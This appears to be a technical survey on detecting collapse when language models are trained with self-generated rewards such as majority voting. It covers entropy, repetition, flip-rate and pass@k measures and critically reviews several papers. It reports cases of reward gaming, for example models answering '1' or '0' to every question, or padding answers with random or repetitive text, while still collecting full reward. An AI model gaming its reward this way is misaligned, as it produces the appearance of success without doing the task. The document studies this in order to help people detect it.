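After 1,200 training steps on DAPO, the model trained by Shafayat and colleagues answered "1" to every prompt they looked at. Its responses no longer contained any mathematics. One was the word "espionage", a dash and the boxed answer, and another was the boxed answer with a few unrelated words around it. The researchers describe the tokens before the answer as essentially random, with very high entropy. A majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer, so the random text did not lower it.

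Token entropy can move in either direction. He et al. found that it fell faster with majority voting than with reference answers, but it was very high in Shafayat et al.'s collapsed model. An alarm that triggers only on low token entropy would have missed the second case, so the developer needs an upper limit too.

The text can also stay readable while the answers collapse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* shows two responses from a 3-billion-parameter model after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. In one, the model correctly calculates that a sugar solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose. In the other, it derives the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. In both, it then gives "0" as the final answer and receives the full reward. A developer who measured only length, repetition or fluency could easily have missed this collapse, which would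 have been visible in the share of responses giving the most common answer.

Pooled answers can also settle ambiguous reports of collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model directly on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 and found that its predictions degenerated to a single response for nearly every question, although accuracy stayed high. They describe this as the same degenerate behaviour as in the long runs. But a model that gave the same answer to all 30 questions could hardly have kept its accuracy. The result fits a locked majority better, where the model gives a separate fixed answer to each question. Counting the distinct majority answers would confirm this.

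### How the text fails under different rewards

He and colleagues also compared five self-generated rewards on the same model and problems, tuning the settings separately for each. Training on majority vote or self-certainty degraded the model slowly, and neither caused collapse within one pass through the data. The other three damaged the model's text in ways that follow from their formulas.

One of these is the probability of the whole response, and another is its logarithm divided by the length $T$:

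$$r_{\text{prob}}(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad r_{\text{avg}}(y)=\frac1T\log r_{\text{prob}}(y).$$

With $r_{\text{prob}}$, every extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response gets a reward of about 0.35 and a 100-token response gets about 0.00003. The model learned to give very short answers, and its token entropy also fell.

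Dividing by the length removes this advantage but favors padding a response with repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict and raises the average. The token-entropy reward has the same weakness. If 100 tokens of reasoning have an average entropy of 0.5 nats, and the model adds 100 tokens of repetition at 0.02 nats, the average drops to 0.26 although the reasoning hasn't changed. The model filled its responses with repetitive text under both averaged rewards.

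He et al. suggest that normalising by length, for example by using the average log-probability, would probably reduce the shortening. But the average log-probability is $r_{\text{avg}}$, which failed in the same experiment because it led to repetitive text, so normalising would probably replace shortening with repetition.

These results come from one small model and one training set, so another model might fail differently under the same reward. They still give a developer reason to watch response length first if the reward multiplies probabilities, and repetition first if it averages confidence over tokens. Length alone is hard to interpret because training can change it for good reasons, and the average can hide a mix of very short responses and responses that reach the length limit. It is better to plot the whole distribution and the share of responses that reach the limit.

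A common measure of repetition is the share of $n$-grams (sequences of $n$ consecutive tokens) that have already occurred in the same response. For example, the second half of a 400-token response might consist of one new ten-token sentence written 20 times. If nothing else repeats, 210 of the response's 397 four-token sequences are distinct, so the repetition rate is 47%.

Repetition counts can miss degenerate text, as Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) found in *ECHO* while studying preference optimisation, which trains a model on responses that are already ranked rather than on a self-generated signal. Fourteen of their 17 base models collapsed. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model chose the best response in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists, yet 96% of its own samples were degenerate, mostly repeating the meaningless token "textt". The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model had a repetition rate of 0%,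 but 11 of 12 saved samples cycled through forms of the word "crash".

Li and colleagues therefore added two measures. They counted samples dominated by a single word stem, and they computed each sample's average negative log-probability per token under the base model, which is higher for less probable text. The second measure should also detect the unrelated words in Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model, which contain little repetition but would be very improbable. But a loop can be more probable than normal text once it has started, so here too the developer should look for both unusually high and unusually low values.

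Researchers can also look for problems before the samples degenerate. Li and colleagues ran the trained model and the base model over the same fixed responses and measured which tokens gained the probability that the base model's preferred tokens lost. In the Llama model, 89% of it went to "textt". Nobody seems to have tried this measurement on runs with a self-generated reward, but it needs no labels and would be easy to add.

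### The number of training questions

Whether a run collapses depends strongly on how many problems it uses. He and colleagues trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on random subsets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems. Each run had 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, and the runs on 32 problems never collapsed, while the runs on 512 always did.

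All runs take the same number of steps, which makes the comparison fair in one respect, but they differ in how often they repeat each question. Each run processes 19,200 questions in total, so the model trains on each question 600 times when there are 32, about 38 times when there are 512, and only a little more than once when there are 16,384. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of having many questions from the effect of seeing each one rarely.

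He et al. attribute the stable runs to local overfitting. That fits the small drift from the base model, but it doesn't predict where the boundary between stable and collapsing runs should be. Ding's theory of a shared direction does predict it, based on the balance between the number of questions and the number of repetitions.

### A race between separate answers and a shared one

Ding starts with a single question that has two possible answers, + and −. The model gives + with probability $p$, and its logit is $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a positive logit means that it prefers +. Three samples vote. A sample of + is in the majority unless both of the others are −, which gives it a chance of $1-(1-p)^2$ of being rewarded. For a sample of − the chance is $1-p^2$. The average change in the logit is $p(1-p)$ times the difference:

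$$F(z)=p(1-p)\big[p^2-(1-p)^2\big]=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This drift is positive when + is the more likely answer and negative when − is, so the more likely answer to each question becomes even more likely. The drift is zero at $p=0.5$, grows in size as the gap between the two answers widens, peaks at a logit of about 1.32 ($p\approx0.79$), and then shrinks as the model becomes certain.

Now suppose there are $N$ questions, half of them with logit $a$ and the other half with logit $-a$. If something shifts every logit by a small amount $w$ along the direction they share, the average drift over all questions is

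$$\tfrac12\big[F(a+w)-F(a-w)\big]\approx F'(a)\,w.$$

With $a=0.5$ and $w=0.1$, the questions that favour + drift upwards at 0.067, while those that favour − drift downwards at 0.047. These drifts no longer cancel, so the shared direction moves further towards +. Once the logits pass 1.32, the slope $F'$ is negative, so the questions that favour − drift faster and the shift shrinks.

How far the shared bias gets before that point depends on two rates:

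$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\eta\lambda^2F'(a)\,w,\qquad\frac{da}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(a),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the coupling to the shared direction. Only the second rate falls as $N$ grows, so more questions leave the shared bias more time.

Dividing one equation by the other eliminates time. Integrating from the initial logit $a_0$ to the peak at 1.32 gives the total growth of $\ln w$, which Ding calls the amplification:

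$$\Lambda=\lambda^2N\ln\frac{F^{*}}{F(a_0)},$$

with $F^{*}\approx0.0962$ the drift at the peak. In simulations with sampled votes, about half of the runs collapsed when $\Lambda$ was near 2.6, which corresponds to a 13-fold growth of the bias.

As an example, take an initial logit of 0.5, which means that the model gives its favourite a probability of 0.62. The drift is then 0.0576, and the logarithm is $\ln(0.0962/0.0576)\approx0.514$. With a coupling of $\lambda=0.1$, the critical number of questions is

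$$N_c=\frac{2.6}{0.1^2\times0.514}\approx506.$$

Ding's simulations at these settings gave about 536. The formula and the simulations agree well over a wide range. For an initial logit of 1.1, the formula gives about 10,100 and the simulations gave 8,740.

The critical number of 506 assumes a coupling of 0.1, which was chosen for illustration, so it can't be taken as an explanation of the boundary between 128 and 512 that He and colleagues observed. At that coupling, training on one question moves every other question's logit about 1% as far as it moves that question's own. A coupling of 0.2 would give a critical number of 126, and 0.05 would give about 2,000. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so there is no measured coupling to put into the formula.

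Some of the theory's qualitative predictions can be compared with real runs. When every question started with a logit above 1.32, no question changed its favourite answer in 288 simulated runs, even with far more questions than would make an uncertain model collapse. This would help explain why Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse, within the same training budget, on the easiest third of their problems, even when they selected those problems by vote share, which needs no labels. A minority of uncertain questions can still cause collapse. With 30% of the questions at a logit of 0.3 and the rest at 2, the simulated critical number was about 14,700.

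The effect of sampling more answers per question is less clear. In Ding's simulations, larger votes made training safer: going from three samples to 16 raised the critical number from 548 to 1,557. However, He et al. found that their models collapsed sooner with 32 samples than with eight. The results aren't strictly contradictory, because the first concerns how many questions cause a collapse and the second how many steps it takes. But the theory doesn't obviously explain the faster collapse, so developers can't count on larger votes for protection.

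Ding's experiments on the small Transformer that compares sums of digits test the cause more directly. With one version of the network, none of six runs collapsed on 16 questions, and all six collapsed on 512 or more. None of 168 runs collapsed without a shared direction, but a sufficiently strong shared bias brought collapse back in 335 of 336 runs.

Ding's forecasts were right in 71% of cases, while always predicting a collapse would have been right in 73%. The forecasts were better at ranking runs. In 87% of pairs with one collapsing run and one stable run, the collapsing run had the higher predicted risk. A developer could use the forecasts to choose the safer of two configurations, but not to decide whether a particular number of questions is safe.

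Ye and colleagues try to prevent the shared answer by ignoring the gradient from the final answer's tokens during the update, so the model can change its answers only through its reasoning. Training stayed stable on three models. But they also replaced the majority vote with a softer reward based on how common each answer is, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the stability comes from ignoring the answer tokens.

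### When pooled entropy is part of the reward

Low pooled entropy reveals the constant solution, so one way to discourage that solution is to reward high pooled entropy during training, as Ding's balance bonus does. Without the bonus, seven of eight runs ended on a constant answer. With a bonus weight of 0.5 or more, none of 24 runs did.

By the measures in this section, those 24 runs looked healthy. Their answers were split roughly 55 to 45 between the two options, for a pooled entropy of 0.99 bits out of a possible 1. The model typically gave its answer a probability of about 99.9%. But accuracy had fallen from 82% to near 50%. Ding compared the model's answers with simple features of the digits, and none matched them more than 58% of the time.

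This seems to happen because the network had other shared directions, which push some questions towards + and others towards −. The three strongest were between 16% and 35% as strong as the direction behind the constant answer. Each is subject to the same instability, and the bonus doesn't counteract them because they keep the answers balanced. Ding concludes that a full remedy would have to suppress every shared direction that doesn't agree with the model's current answers.

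A bonus of this kind also pushes a model towards balanced answers when the correct answers are unbalanced. If 90% of the statements in a set are true, a perfect model has a pooled entropy of only 0.47 bits, and the bonus would reward it for getting some of them wrong. Whatever the correct balance is, a developer who trains on pooled entropy can no longer use it as independent evidence, because it will stay high whether or not the answers are right.

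## Tracking the majority answer to each question

Entropy pooled across questions doesn't show when a question's majority answer has stopped changing, because different questions can settle on different answers. A separate record for each question shows when its majority answer stopped changing and how close the votes were before that. These records can be built from the samples already drawn for the reward.

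### What to record

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, keep such a record as part of a training method called TTRL-Guard. Suppose the model answers a question $n$ times on each visit. On visit $t$, $m_t$ of the samples give the majority answer, and over the last $W$ visits the majority answer has differed from that of the visit before $c_t$ times. The vote share and the flip rate are

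$$v_t=\frac{m_t}{n},\qquad f_t=\frac{c_t}{W}.$$

Lin and colleagues use $W=5$ and permanently mark a question as contested once its flip rate exceeds 0.3. With five comparisons, the flip rate is always a multiple of 0.2, so a question becomes contested when its majority answer changes at least twice within a window.

The table below shows two invented questions over ten visits, with eight samples per visit. The flip rate starts at visit 6, the first visit with enough votes for a full window.

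| Visit | Question 1: majority and votes | Flip rate | Question 2: majority and votes | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, 3 of 8 | | A, 3 of 8 | |
| 2 | B, 4 of 8 | | D, 3 of 8 | |
| 3 | B, 5 of 8 | | A, 4 of 8 | |
| 4 | B, 5 of 8 | | A, 4 of 8 | |
| 5 | B, 6 of 8 | | D, 4 of 8 | |
| 6 | B, 7 of 8 | 0.2 | D, 5 of 8 | 0.6 |
| 7 | B, 8 of 8 | 0 | D, 6 of 8 | 0.4 |
| 8 | B, 8 of 8 | 0 | D, 7 of 8 | 0.2 |
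| 9 | B, 8 of 8 | 0 | D, 8 of 8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | B, 8 of 8 | 0 | D, 8 of 8 | 0 |

Question 1 settles early and is never contested. Question 2 is contested from visit 6 onwards. By visit 10, both have a flip rate of 0 and a vote share of 1, so they differ only in the flag.

A window of a few visits can span many training steps. Lin and colleagues used batches of eight questions, so on a 500-question set each question came up about once every 62 steps, and a window of five visits covered more than 300 steps. If a run passes through its data only once, no question is visited twice, so the flip rate can't be computed. In that case the developer can pick a fixed panel of questions from the pool and sample it at regular intervals. The inside canaries are an obvious choice for this panel.

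A vote can also flip when the model hasn't changed. On the four-option question from the invented exam, the base model gives its most likely answer with probability 0.5. Two successive votes by the frozen model disagree about 39% of the time with eight samples and about 6% with 32. A five-comparison window would mark the question as contested roughly 65% of the time with eight samples and 12% with 32. A flip rate therefore means little until the developer has measured the frozen base model's flip rate with the same number of samples.

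A unanimous vote is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the model gave its most likely answer only 69% of the time, all eight samples would still agree in about one vote in 20. It takes 59 unanimous samples to show, with 95% confidence, that an answer has more than 95% of the probability.

### Questions that got worse

Lin and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B with a majority-vote reward on the unlabeled test questions of four mathematics benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500). This method is known as test-time reinforcement learning. Each vote used 64 samples, and the update used 32 of them.

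They then sorted the questions by how the share of correct samples had changed. Across the three models on MATH-500 and AIME 2025, 44.5% of questions were right throughout, 0.7% were learned and 21.6% were degraded. Most of the rest were wrong throughout. Because 500 of every 530 questions come from MATH-500, the degraded share is close to the average of the three models' MATH-500 results, which vary widely: 53.8% for Llama, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. The paper describes the 21.6% as a share of the initially solvable questions, but it matches the results for each model only if it is a share of all questions.

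The paper's appendix defines the categories, using a question's average accuracy over the first three checkpoints as its initial accuracy and its average over the last five as its final accuracy. A degraded question starts at 50% or more and loses over 20 points, so one that falls from 95% to 74% can count as degraded even though its majority answer is still right. That question also meets the definition of "stable always right", although the paper calls the categories mutually exclusive. A learned question starts below 15% and reaches at least 50%, so one that rises from 20% to 100% falls under "marginal stable" instead.

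Lin and colleagues point out that degraded questions outnumber learned ones by 31 to 1, but this ratio compares a lenient definition of loss with a strict definition of gain. Qwen3-4B gained 36 points on MATH-500, but only 0.4% of the questions counted as learned. Some of its improvement may also have come before the third checkpoint and so been counted as initial ability. Comparing with the frozen base model avoids that problem.

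A more serious difficulty is that the results for individual questions contradict the reported accuracy. For Llama on MATH-500, Lin and colleagues report that 53.8% of questions degraded, while pass@1 (the accuracy of a single sample) rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. They explain that the average hides the damage, but this would require large gains on other questions, and almost none gained. The degraded questions lost 63 points on average, the questions that were always wrong stayed wrong, and fewer than 1% of questions were in a category that could contain large gains. The average changes in each category add up to a fall of about 36 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, they add up to a fall of about 9 points, against a reported rise of 3.8.

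The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. It describes Llama's accuracy curve as stable or slightly rising, so measuring accuracy at an earlier checkpoint doesn't seem to account for the difference. Until someone resolves this, the 53.8% is weak evidence about how much damage majority voting does. A developer can avoid the same problem by averaging the records of all canaries and checking that the result matches the accuracy from the regular evaluation.

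The paper also reports that, for Llama on MATH-500, the share of correct samples fell from 41.1% while the flip rate was high to 3.3% once flipping had stopped. These figures seem to cover only the questions that ended up degraded or always wrong, since they come from the analysis of those questions and a model with 3.3% correct samples overall couldn't reach 52.1%. If so, some of the fall comes from how the questions were selected, because questions chosen for ending badly must have few correct samples at the end. Even so, many of these questions had plenty of correct samples before flipping stopped.

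The paper uses "match rate" in two senses. In the introduction, it is the share of questions whose majority answer is correct, which requires labels. In the method, it is the vote share, which doesn't. A rise in the first means that more of the majority answers are correct, whereas a rise in the second only means that the samples agree more.

### Why a falling flip rate is ambiguous

In Lin and colleagues' runs, the flip rate peaked early and then fell, and accuracy visibly dropped only afterwards, so they propose the flip rate as an early warning. But flipping also stops when the majority answer to a question settles on the correct one. In the table above, the flips on question 2 mean the model is learning the correct answer if that answer is D, but losing it if it is A. The developer needs labelled canaries to tell which is happening.

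The record is more useful if it also includes the base model's majority answer to each question. In the invented exam, LOCKED, WRONG-RULE and SOUND all end with a flip rate of 0, but LOCKED keeps the base model's majority answer on every question, while SOUND must have changed at least 35 of them. The share of changed majority answers therefore separates LOCKED from SOUND without labels. It doesn't separate SOUND from WRONG-RULE, which has changed majority answers too. Plotting the new answers is also useful, because if many questions switch to the same answer within a few visits, the model may be moving towards the constant solution.

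### Does a contested history help?

Lin and colleagues say that the contested flag separates questions that settle harmlessly on the right answer from those on which a wrong answer takes over, but their method, TTRL-Guard, doesn't use it that way. If a question was once contested and now has an average vote share above 0.5, TTRL-Guard treats it as high-risk and skips its update with a probability of 70%. If a question was never contested and its average vote share is above 0.6, the method lowers its weight by 15%, on the grounds that it is probably stuck on a wrong answer. By visit 10, the method would treat both questions in the table as suspect, one because it was once contested and the other because it never was.

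The full method reduced the reported damage. On MATH-500, the share of questions with a marked decline (including a category of milder losses) fell from 60.2% to 28.0% for Llama and from 15.8% to 5.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. But skipping updates on confident questions would slow any kind of sharpening, whether or not the flag picks out the right questions. The paper lacks a fair control, which would skip the same number of confident questions at random. It also doesn't report how often contested questions ended up wrong compared with uncontested ones.

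The paper reports stable results for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4. This is also weaker evidence than it seems that the exact threshold hardly matters, because with five comparisons, every threshold from 0.2 to just under 0.4 marks the same questions.

The flag is worth keeping as a description of what happened to a question, but before using it to predict errors, a developer should count how many contested canaries and how many uncontested ones ended up wrong.

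Vote share can also decide whether a question gets a positive reward. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, reward the majority answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. A 4–3 vote among eight samples fails this test because the lead is exactly 12.5 points. The rule addresses the large weight that small majorities get when rewards are divided by their standard deviation. If two of eight samples form the majority, each gets an advantage of 1.73, compared with 0.38 when seven agree.

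When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with ordinary majority voting on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, its accuracy peaked at 14.5% and then fell. With the paper's method, it reached 41.6%. Because the method also penalises rare, uncertain answers, the comparison doesn't show how much the vote thresholds contributed. The thresholds can't filter out a wrong answer that wins by a large majority, such as 8–0.

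### Predicting the winner before training

A flip rate of 0 means the contest between two answers is probably over. Hwang and colleagues tried to predict the winner before the contest began. In one of their simulations, the initial runner-up won 30% of the runs, and by their formula, halving the step size would cut its chance to about 23%. In 90% of the runs, the lead changed for the last time long before the typical question locked in. The flip rate can therefore reach 0 while the vote share is still moderate, and a developer who waits for a 95% vote share before intervening will usually be too late to affect which answer wins.

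To make predictions for real models, they measured how an update to each of ten answer letters would shift the scores of the others. They then simulated training, holding these effects fixed, and recorded the predictions before the real runs. They scored these predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. For models trained on one question at a time, the predictions scored between 0.117 and 0.159. A logistic regression on the starting probabilities scored 0.057 to 0.084 worse, even though they had fitted it to the outcomes.

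Predicting the outcomes required accounting for how the answers affect one another. Lowering the probability of the less likely answers also lowers that of whichever leading answer shares more of the model's parameters with them. A simpler formula that ignored this effect predicted the outcomes accurately only with steps 12 to 40 times larger than the real ones.

The predictions ranked questions well, but their probabilities were overconfident for the two smaller models and underconfident for the 7-billion-parameter one. The simulation still predicted well for sets of 64 questions trained together. It predicted that the initial favourite would win on 67% of questions, and the favourite won on 68%.

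For monitoring, the forecast is most useful for choosing which questions to label, since it identifies those whose outcome is still uncertain. It can be an improvement when the runner-up overtakes the leading answer. For 113 of the 500 questions used with the smallest Qwen model, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was right. The method can't yet handle models that write out their reasoning. For those models, the gap between the base model's two most common answers is a rougher guide to which questions are uncertain.

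### The gradient near consensus

The growing penalty for each dissenter, which *JURY-RL* blames for the brittleness of majority voting, has to be weighed against the falling number of dissenters. Averaged over the group, the size of the advantage is

$$v\sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}}+(1-v)\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}=2\sqrt{v(1-v)}.$$

This average equals 1 for an evenly split vote and 0 for a unanimous one. If 63 of 64 samples agree, it is still 0.25, and the one sample that disagrees has an advantage of −7.9. Without the division by the standard deviation, the corresponding average would be $2v(1-v)$, which at 63 of 64 is 6% of its value for an even split. With the division, training therefore keeps strongly penalizing the last dissenting answers for longer.

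If a model gives one answer to a question 99% of the time, a group of eight samples will be unanimous in 92% of votes, but a group of 64 in only 53%. Unanimous groups produce no update. Their share can be recorded without extra sampling, and a high share means that few questions still influence training. In a batch of 128 questions, if 90% of the groups are unanimous, about 13 questions determine the whole update, and errors on different questions are less likely to cancel out. Because a unanimous group produces no update even when its answer is wrong, a shrinking gradient does not show that the model has found the right answers.

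*JURY-RL* uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to verify the majority answer before rewarding it. If verification fails, the method penalises the majority answer and redistributes reward among the others, so the model still receives a training signal. Models trained this way kept producing many distinct answers per question, whereas those trained with majority voting soon converged on a single dominant answer.

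The paper also tests a variant that rewards the majority answer whether or not verification succeeds. By the paper's formula, this variant is identical to plain majority voting, yet with Qwen2.5-7B it scored 51.4% on MATH-500, compared with 71.0% for plain majority voting. The paper attributes the variant's poor results to the reinforcement of false consensus. But since the rewards are the same, either the two runs differed in some way that the paper doesn't report, or two runs with the same reward can end almost 20 points apart. The second possibility is a good reason to repeat any majority-vote run before drawing conclusions from it.

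### Whether a collapsed model can recover

If the record shows that questions are locking in, a developer might add a term to the training objective that favours varied answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong that term has to be. They analyse one question at a time, with a separate parameter for each answer and no sampling noise.

In their simplest case, the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and the extra term pulls the model towards giving all $n$ answers equal probability. If the leading answer has probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally, the two forces balance when the strength $c$ of the extra term is

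$$c=\frac{n}{n-1}M(1-M).$$

For ten answers, this leads to three regimes. Below $c=0.1$, the model always ends up concentrated on one answer. Above about 0.278, it always returns to an even spread. Between these values, the outcome depends on where it starts. With $c=0.2$, a model whose leading answer begins at 20% returns to an even spread, while one that begins at 30% ends with about 76% on that answer. A model that has collapsed to 99% falls to the same 76% and stays there.

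The strength that would have prevented collapse may not be enough to reverse it. A collapsed model recovers only above the upper boundary. The strength needed for prevention rises until the leading answer has half the probability, so acting early takes less strength. The boundaries also depend heavily on the reward. Hwang and Hwang put them at 0.363 and 0.766 for a majority-vote reward with ten answers and 16 samples, so a developer who waited until after the collapse could need twice the strength that would have prevented it.

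In this model, the only stable alternative to commitment is an exactly even spread across the options, so even a language model that recovered would be right only 10% of the time on a ten-option question.

Another remedy is a bonus for rare answers. Hwang and Hwang find that if the bonus is added before rewards are divided by their standard deviation, its coefficient must be above $1/\log(G-1)$ for groups of $G$ samples, or 0.37 for 16 samples. A short calculation gives the same threshold if the bonus is the negative logarithm of an answer's share of the group. With one dissenter, the bonus before scaling is $\log(G-1)$ higher for the dissenter than for each of the others, while the majority-vote reward is 1 lower. The dissenter therefore gets the higher total reward only if the coefficient times $\log(G-1)$ exceeds 1. Dividing by the standard deviation then keeps only the direction of the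 difference. In a group of 16, the lone dissenter gets an advantage of −3.9 for any coefficient below the threshold and +3.9 for any coefficient above it. A bonus with a coefficient just below the threshold therefore has no effect on such a group, which could easily convince a developer that bonuses don't work.

If the bonus is added after the division, the required coefficient is about two to three times larger, so a value that works in one training program may fail in another. Raising the sampling temperature only changes how fast the model collapses. A bonus based on vote counts cannot affect a unanimous group, because every sample in it gets the same reward. Once the samples for a question almost always agree, returning to an earlier checkpoint is likely to be more practical than strengthening the bonus.

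Hwang and Hwang tested the bonus on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which writes out its reasoning. They counted a question as collapsed when one answer made up at least 95% of the samples that contained an answer. Adding the bonus before the division prevented collapse and preserved more correct answers among the samples, but it lowered single-sample accuracy compared with ordinary majority voting. They also prove that any term that treats all answers alike doesn't change the order of their probabilities, so it can keep a correct minority answer available but can't make it the majority.

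## Measuring pass@k against the base model

A correct answer that a model gives only occasionally adds little to its average accuracy, so training can remove the answer without visibly lowering that score. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ samples solves a question, gives rare correct answers more weight as $k$ grows. The developer computes pass@k for the base and trained models on the same canaries and compares the two curves.

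### An unbiased estimate

If a model solves a question with probability $p$ on each attempt, $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. The developer doesn't know $p$, only that $c$ of $n$ samples were correct. Replacing $p$ with $c/n$ gives an estimate that is too low on average, because $(1-p)^k$ is convex in $p$ and noise in $c/n$ therefore raises the average of $(1-c/n)^k$. With $p=0.2$ and 16 samples, this estimate of pass@16 averages 0.90, while the true value is 0.97.

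Counting gives an unbiased estimate. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ samples, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them include no correct sample, so

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The $k$ samples in each set are independent draws, so the probability that none is correct is exactly $(1-p)^k$, and the average over all the sets has the same expectation. If two of eight samples are correct, the estimate of pass@4 is $1-15/70=0.79$, whereas substituting $2/8$ for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^4$ gives 0.68. The developer then averages the estimates over questions. The formula requires $n\ge k$. At $k=n$ it gives 1 for a question with any correct sample and 0 otherwise.

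### The end states of the exam

The base model in the invented exam has a success rate of 0.5 on 60 questions and 0.2 on the other 40, so its pass@k is

$$1-0.6\cdot0.5^k-0.4\cdot0.8^k.$$

| Model | $k=1$ | $k=4$ | $k=16$ | Behind the base model from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.989 | |
| CONSTANT | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | $k=1$ |
| LOCKED | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | $k=3$ |
| WRONG-RULE | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | $k=3$ |
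| SOUND | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | $k=10$ |

The four end states have flat curves because each repeats a single answer to every question, so extra samples add nothing.

SOUND also falls behind the base model, because it always gets the same five questions wrong while the base model answers them correctly given enough samples. A deficit at large $k$ shows that the trained model has lost some correct answers, but it may have gained much more than it lost.

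The lost answers also matter only to a user who can tell which samples are correct. A programmer can run tests on all 16 samples and keep the one that passes. Label-free training is meant for questions without such a check, where users usually choose an answer by majority vote. With enough samples, a vote among the base model's answers gets 60 questions right, not 98.9, so a user who relies on voting loses nothing by switching to SOUND.

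### Whether verified rewards narrow a model

Most measurements of pass@k come from models trained with verified rewards. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models had higher pass@k at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at $k=128$. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training helps a model find solutions more efficiently but adds none that the base model couldn't already produce. If so, the gap between a base model's pass@256 and pass@1, which is the rival predictor to the Model Collapse Step, shows how much training can improve pass@1.

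Liu (2026) argues in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that a loss of this kind is unavoidable under certain conditions. Liu assumes that all questions share a set of solution strategies and that training only changes how often the language model uses each one. The frequencies sum to 1, so using one strategy more means using another less. If each strategy is the only one that solves some question, any change in the frequencies makes at least one question harder.

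Suppose that strategy A solves 70 of 100 questions, strategy B solves the other 30, and the model uses A 60% of the time and B otherwise. Pass@1 is 54% and pass@16 is almost 100%. If training raises the use of A to 90%, pass@1 rises to 66%, but pass@16 drops to 94% because the model now rarely tries B.

Even under this condition, the curves need not cross. If the model's use of A had risen from 40% to 50%, B's questions would have become harder, but pass@k would have improved at every $k$. The curves cross only when the model gets worse at the questions where the base model was weakest, which requires that those questions be solvable only by strategies with below-average success.

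The theorem also depends on each strategy being the *only* one that solves some questions. Liu gives an example with three strategies, each the best for a different question, in which the model can move to the third strategy without making any question harder. The theorem assumes that each strategy's success rate is fixed, so it doesn't cover training that makes a strategy more reliable. It explains how a gain on some questions can make others harder, but it doesn't establish that every gain in a real language model does.

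In at least one case, the trained model stayed ahead at every $k$ measured. *AuxSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to turn descriptions of programming problems into formal specifications, which define what counts as a correct output. It fine-tuned the model on examples, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward based on compiling the specification, running test cases and asking other models to judge the result. At $k=256$, the final model solved 96.3% of 300 test problems, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned model it started from. Within 256 samples, the final model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and the starting model solved one that the final model did not. The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at $k=128$ to 10.6 at $k=256$, so the starting model could still overtake the final one at some much larger $k$. The acceptance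 checks were also imperfect, since expert reviewers confirmed only 90 of 100 accepted outputs.

Differences in how these experiments assign reward may explain part of the disagreement. With a reward of 1 or 0, a question on which every sample fails produces no update. Wang and colleagues gave partial credit for progress such as compiling, and 87.9% of the groups without a passing specification still contained differences in reward that the model could learn from. Their starting model was also weak, with a pass@1 of 18.7%, so there were many problems it could still learn to solve. Nobody has yet varied these two factors separately and measured the effect on pass@k.

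On factual questions, the pass@k curves of the trained and base models converged without clearly crossing. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used verified rewards to train models to answer such questions without writing out any reasoning. With one or two samples, the trained models often matched the base models' results with 16 or 32, but by $k=256$ the gap had mostly closed. Training also led the models to correctly answer between 6% and 13% of the questions whose right answer never appeared in 128 samples from the base model, so an answer missing from 128 samples may still be one the base model can produce, only rarely.

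The choice of starting model matters too. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports that pass@k falls rapidly during supervised fine-tuning on reasoning tasks while pass@1 improves, and that later reinforcement learning or self-improvement doesn't restore it. A comparison that begins after fine-tuning would miss that loss. A missed loss is unlikely to explain the *AuxSpec* result, because fine-tuning there raised pass@4 from 14.3% to 40.7%.

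### Testing whether two curves cross

The pass@k curves of the trained and base models can cross by chance. Estimates at neighbouring values of $k$, such as 50 and 51, reuse the same samples, so a chance dip at one also appears at the other. A crossover also requires the trained model to be ahead at some small $k$ and behind at some larger one. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) presents a test that covers both conditions.

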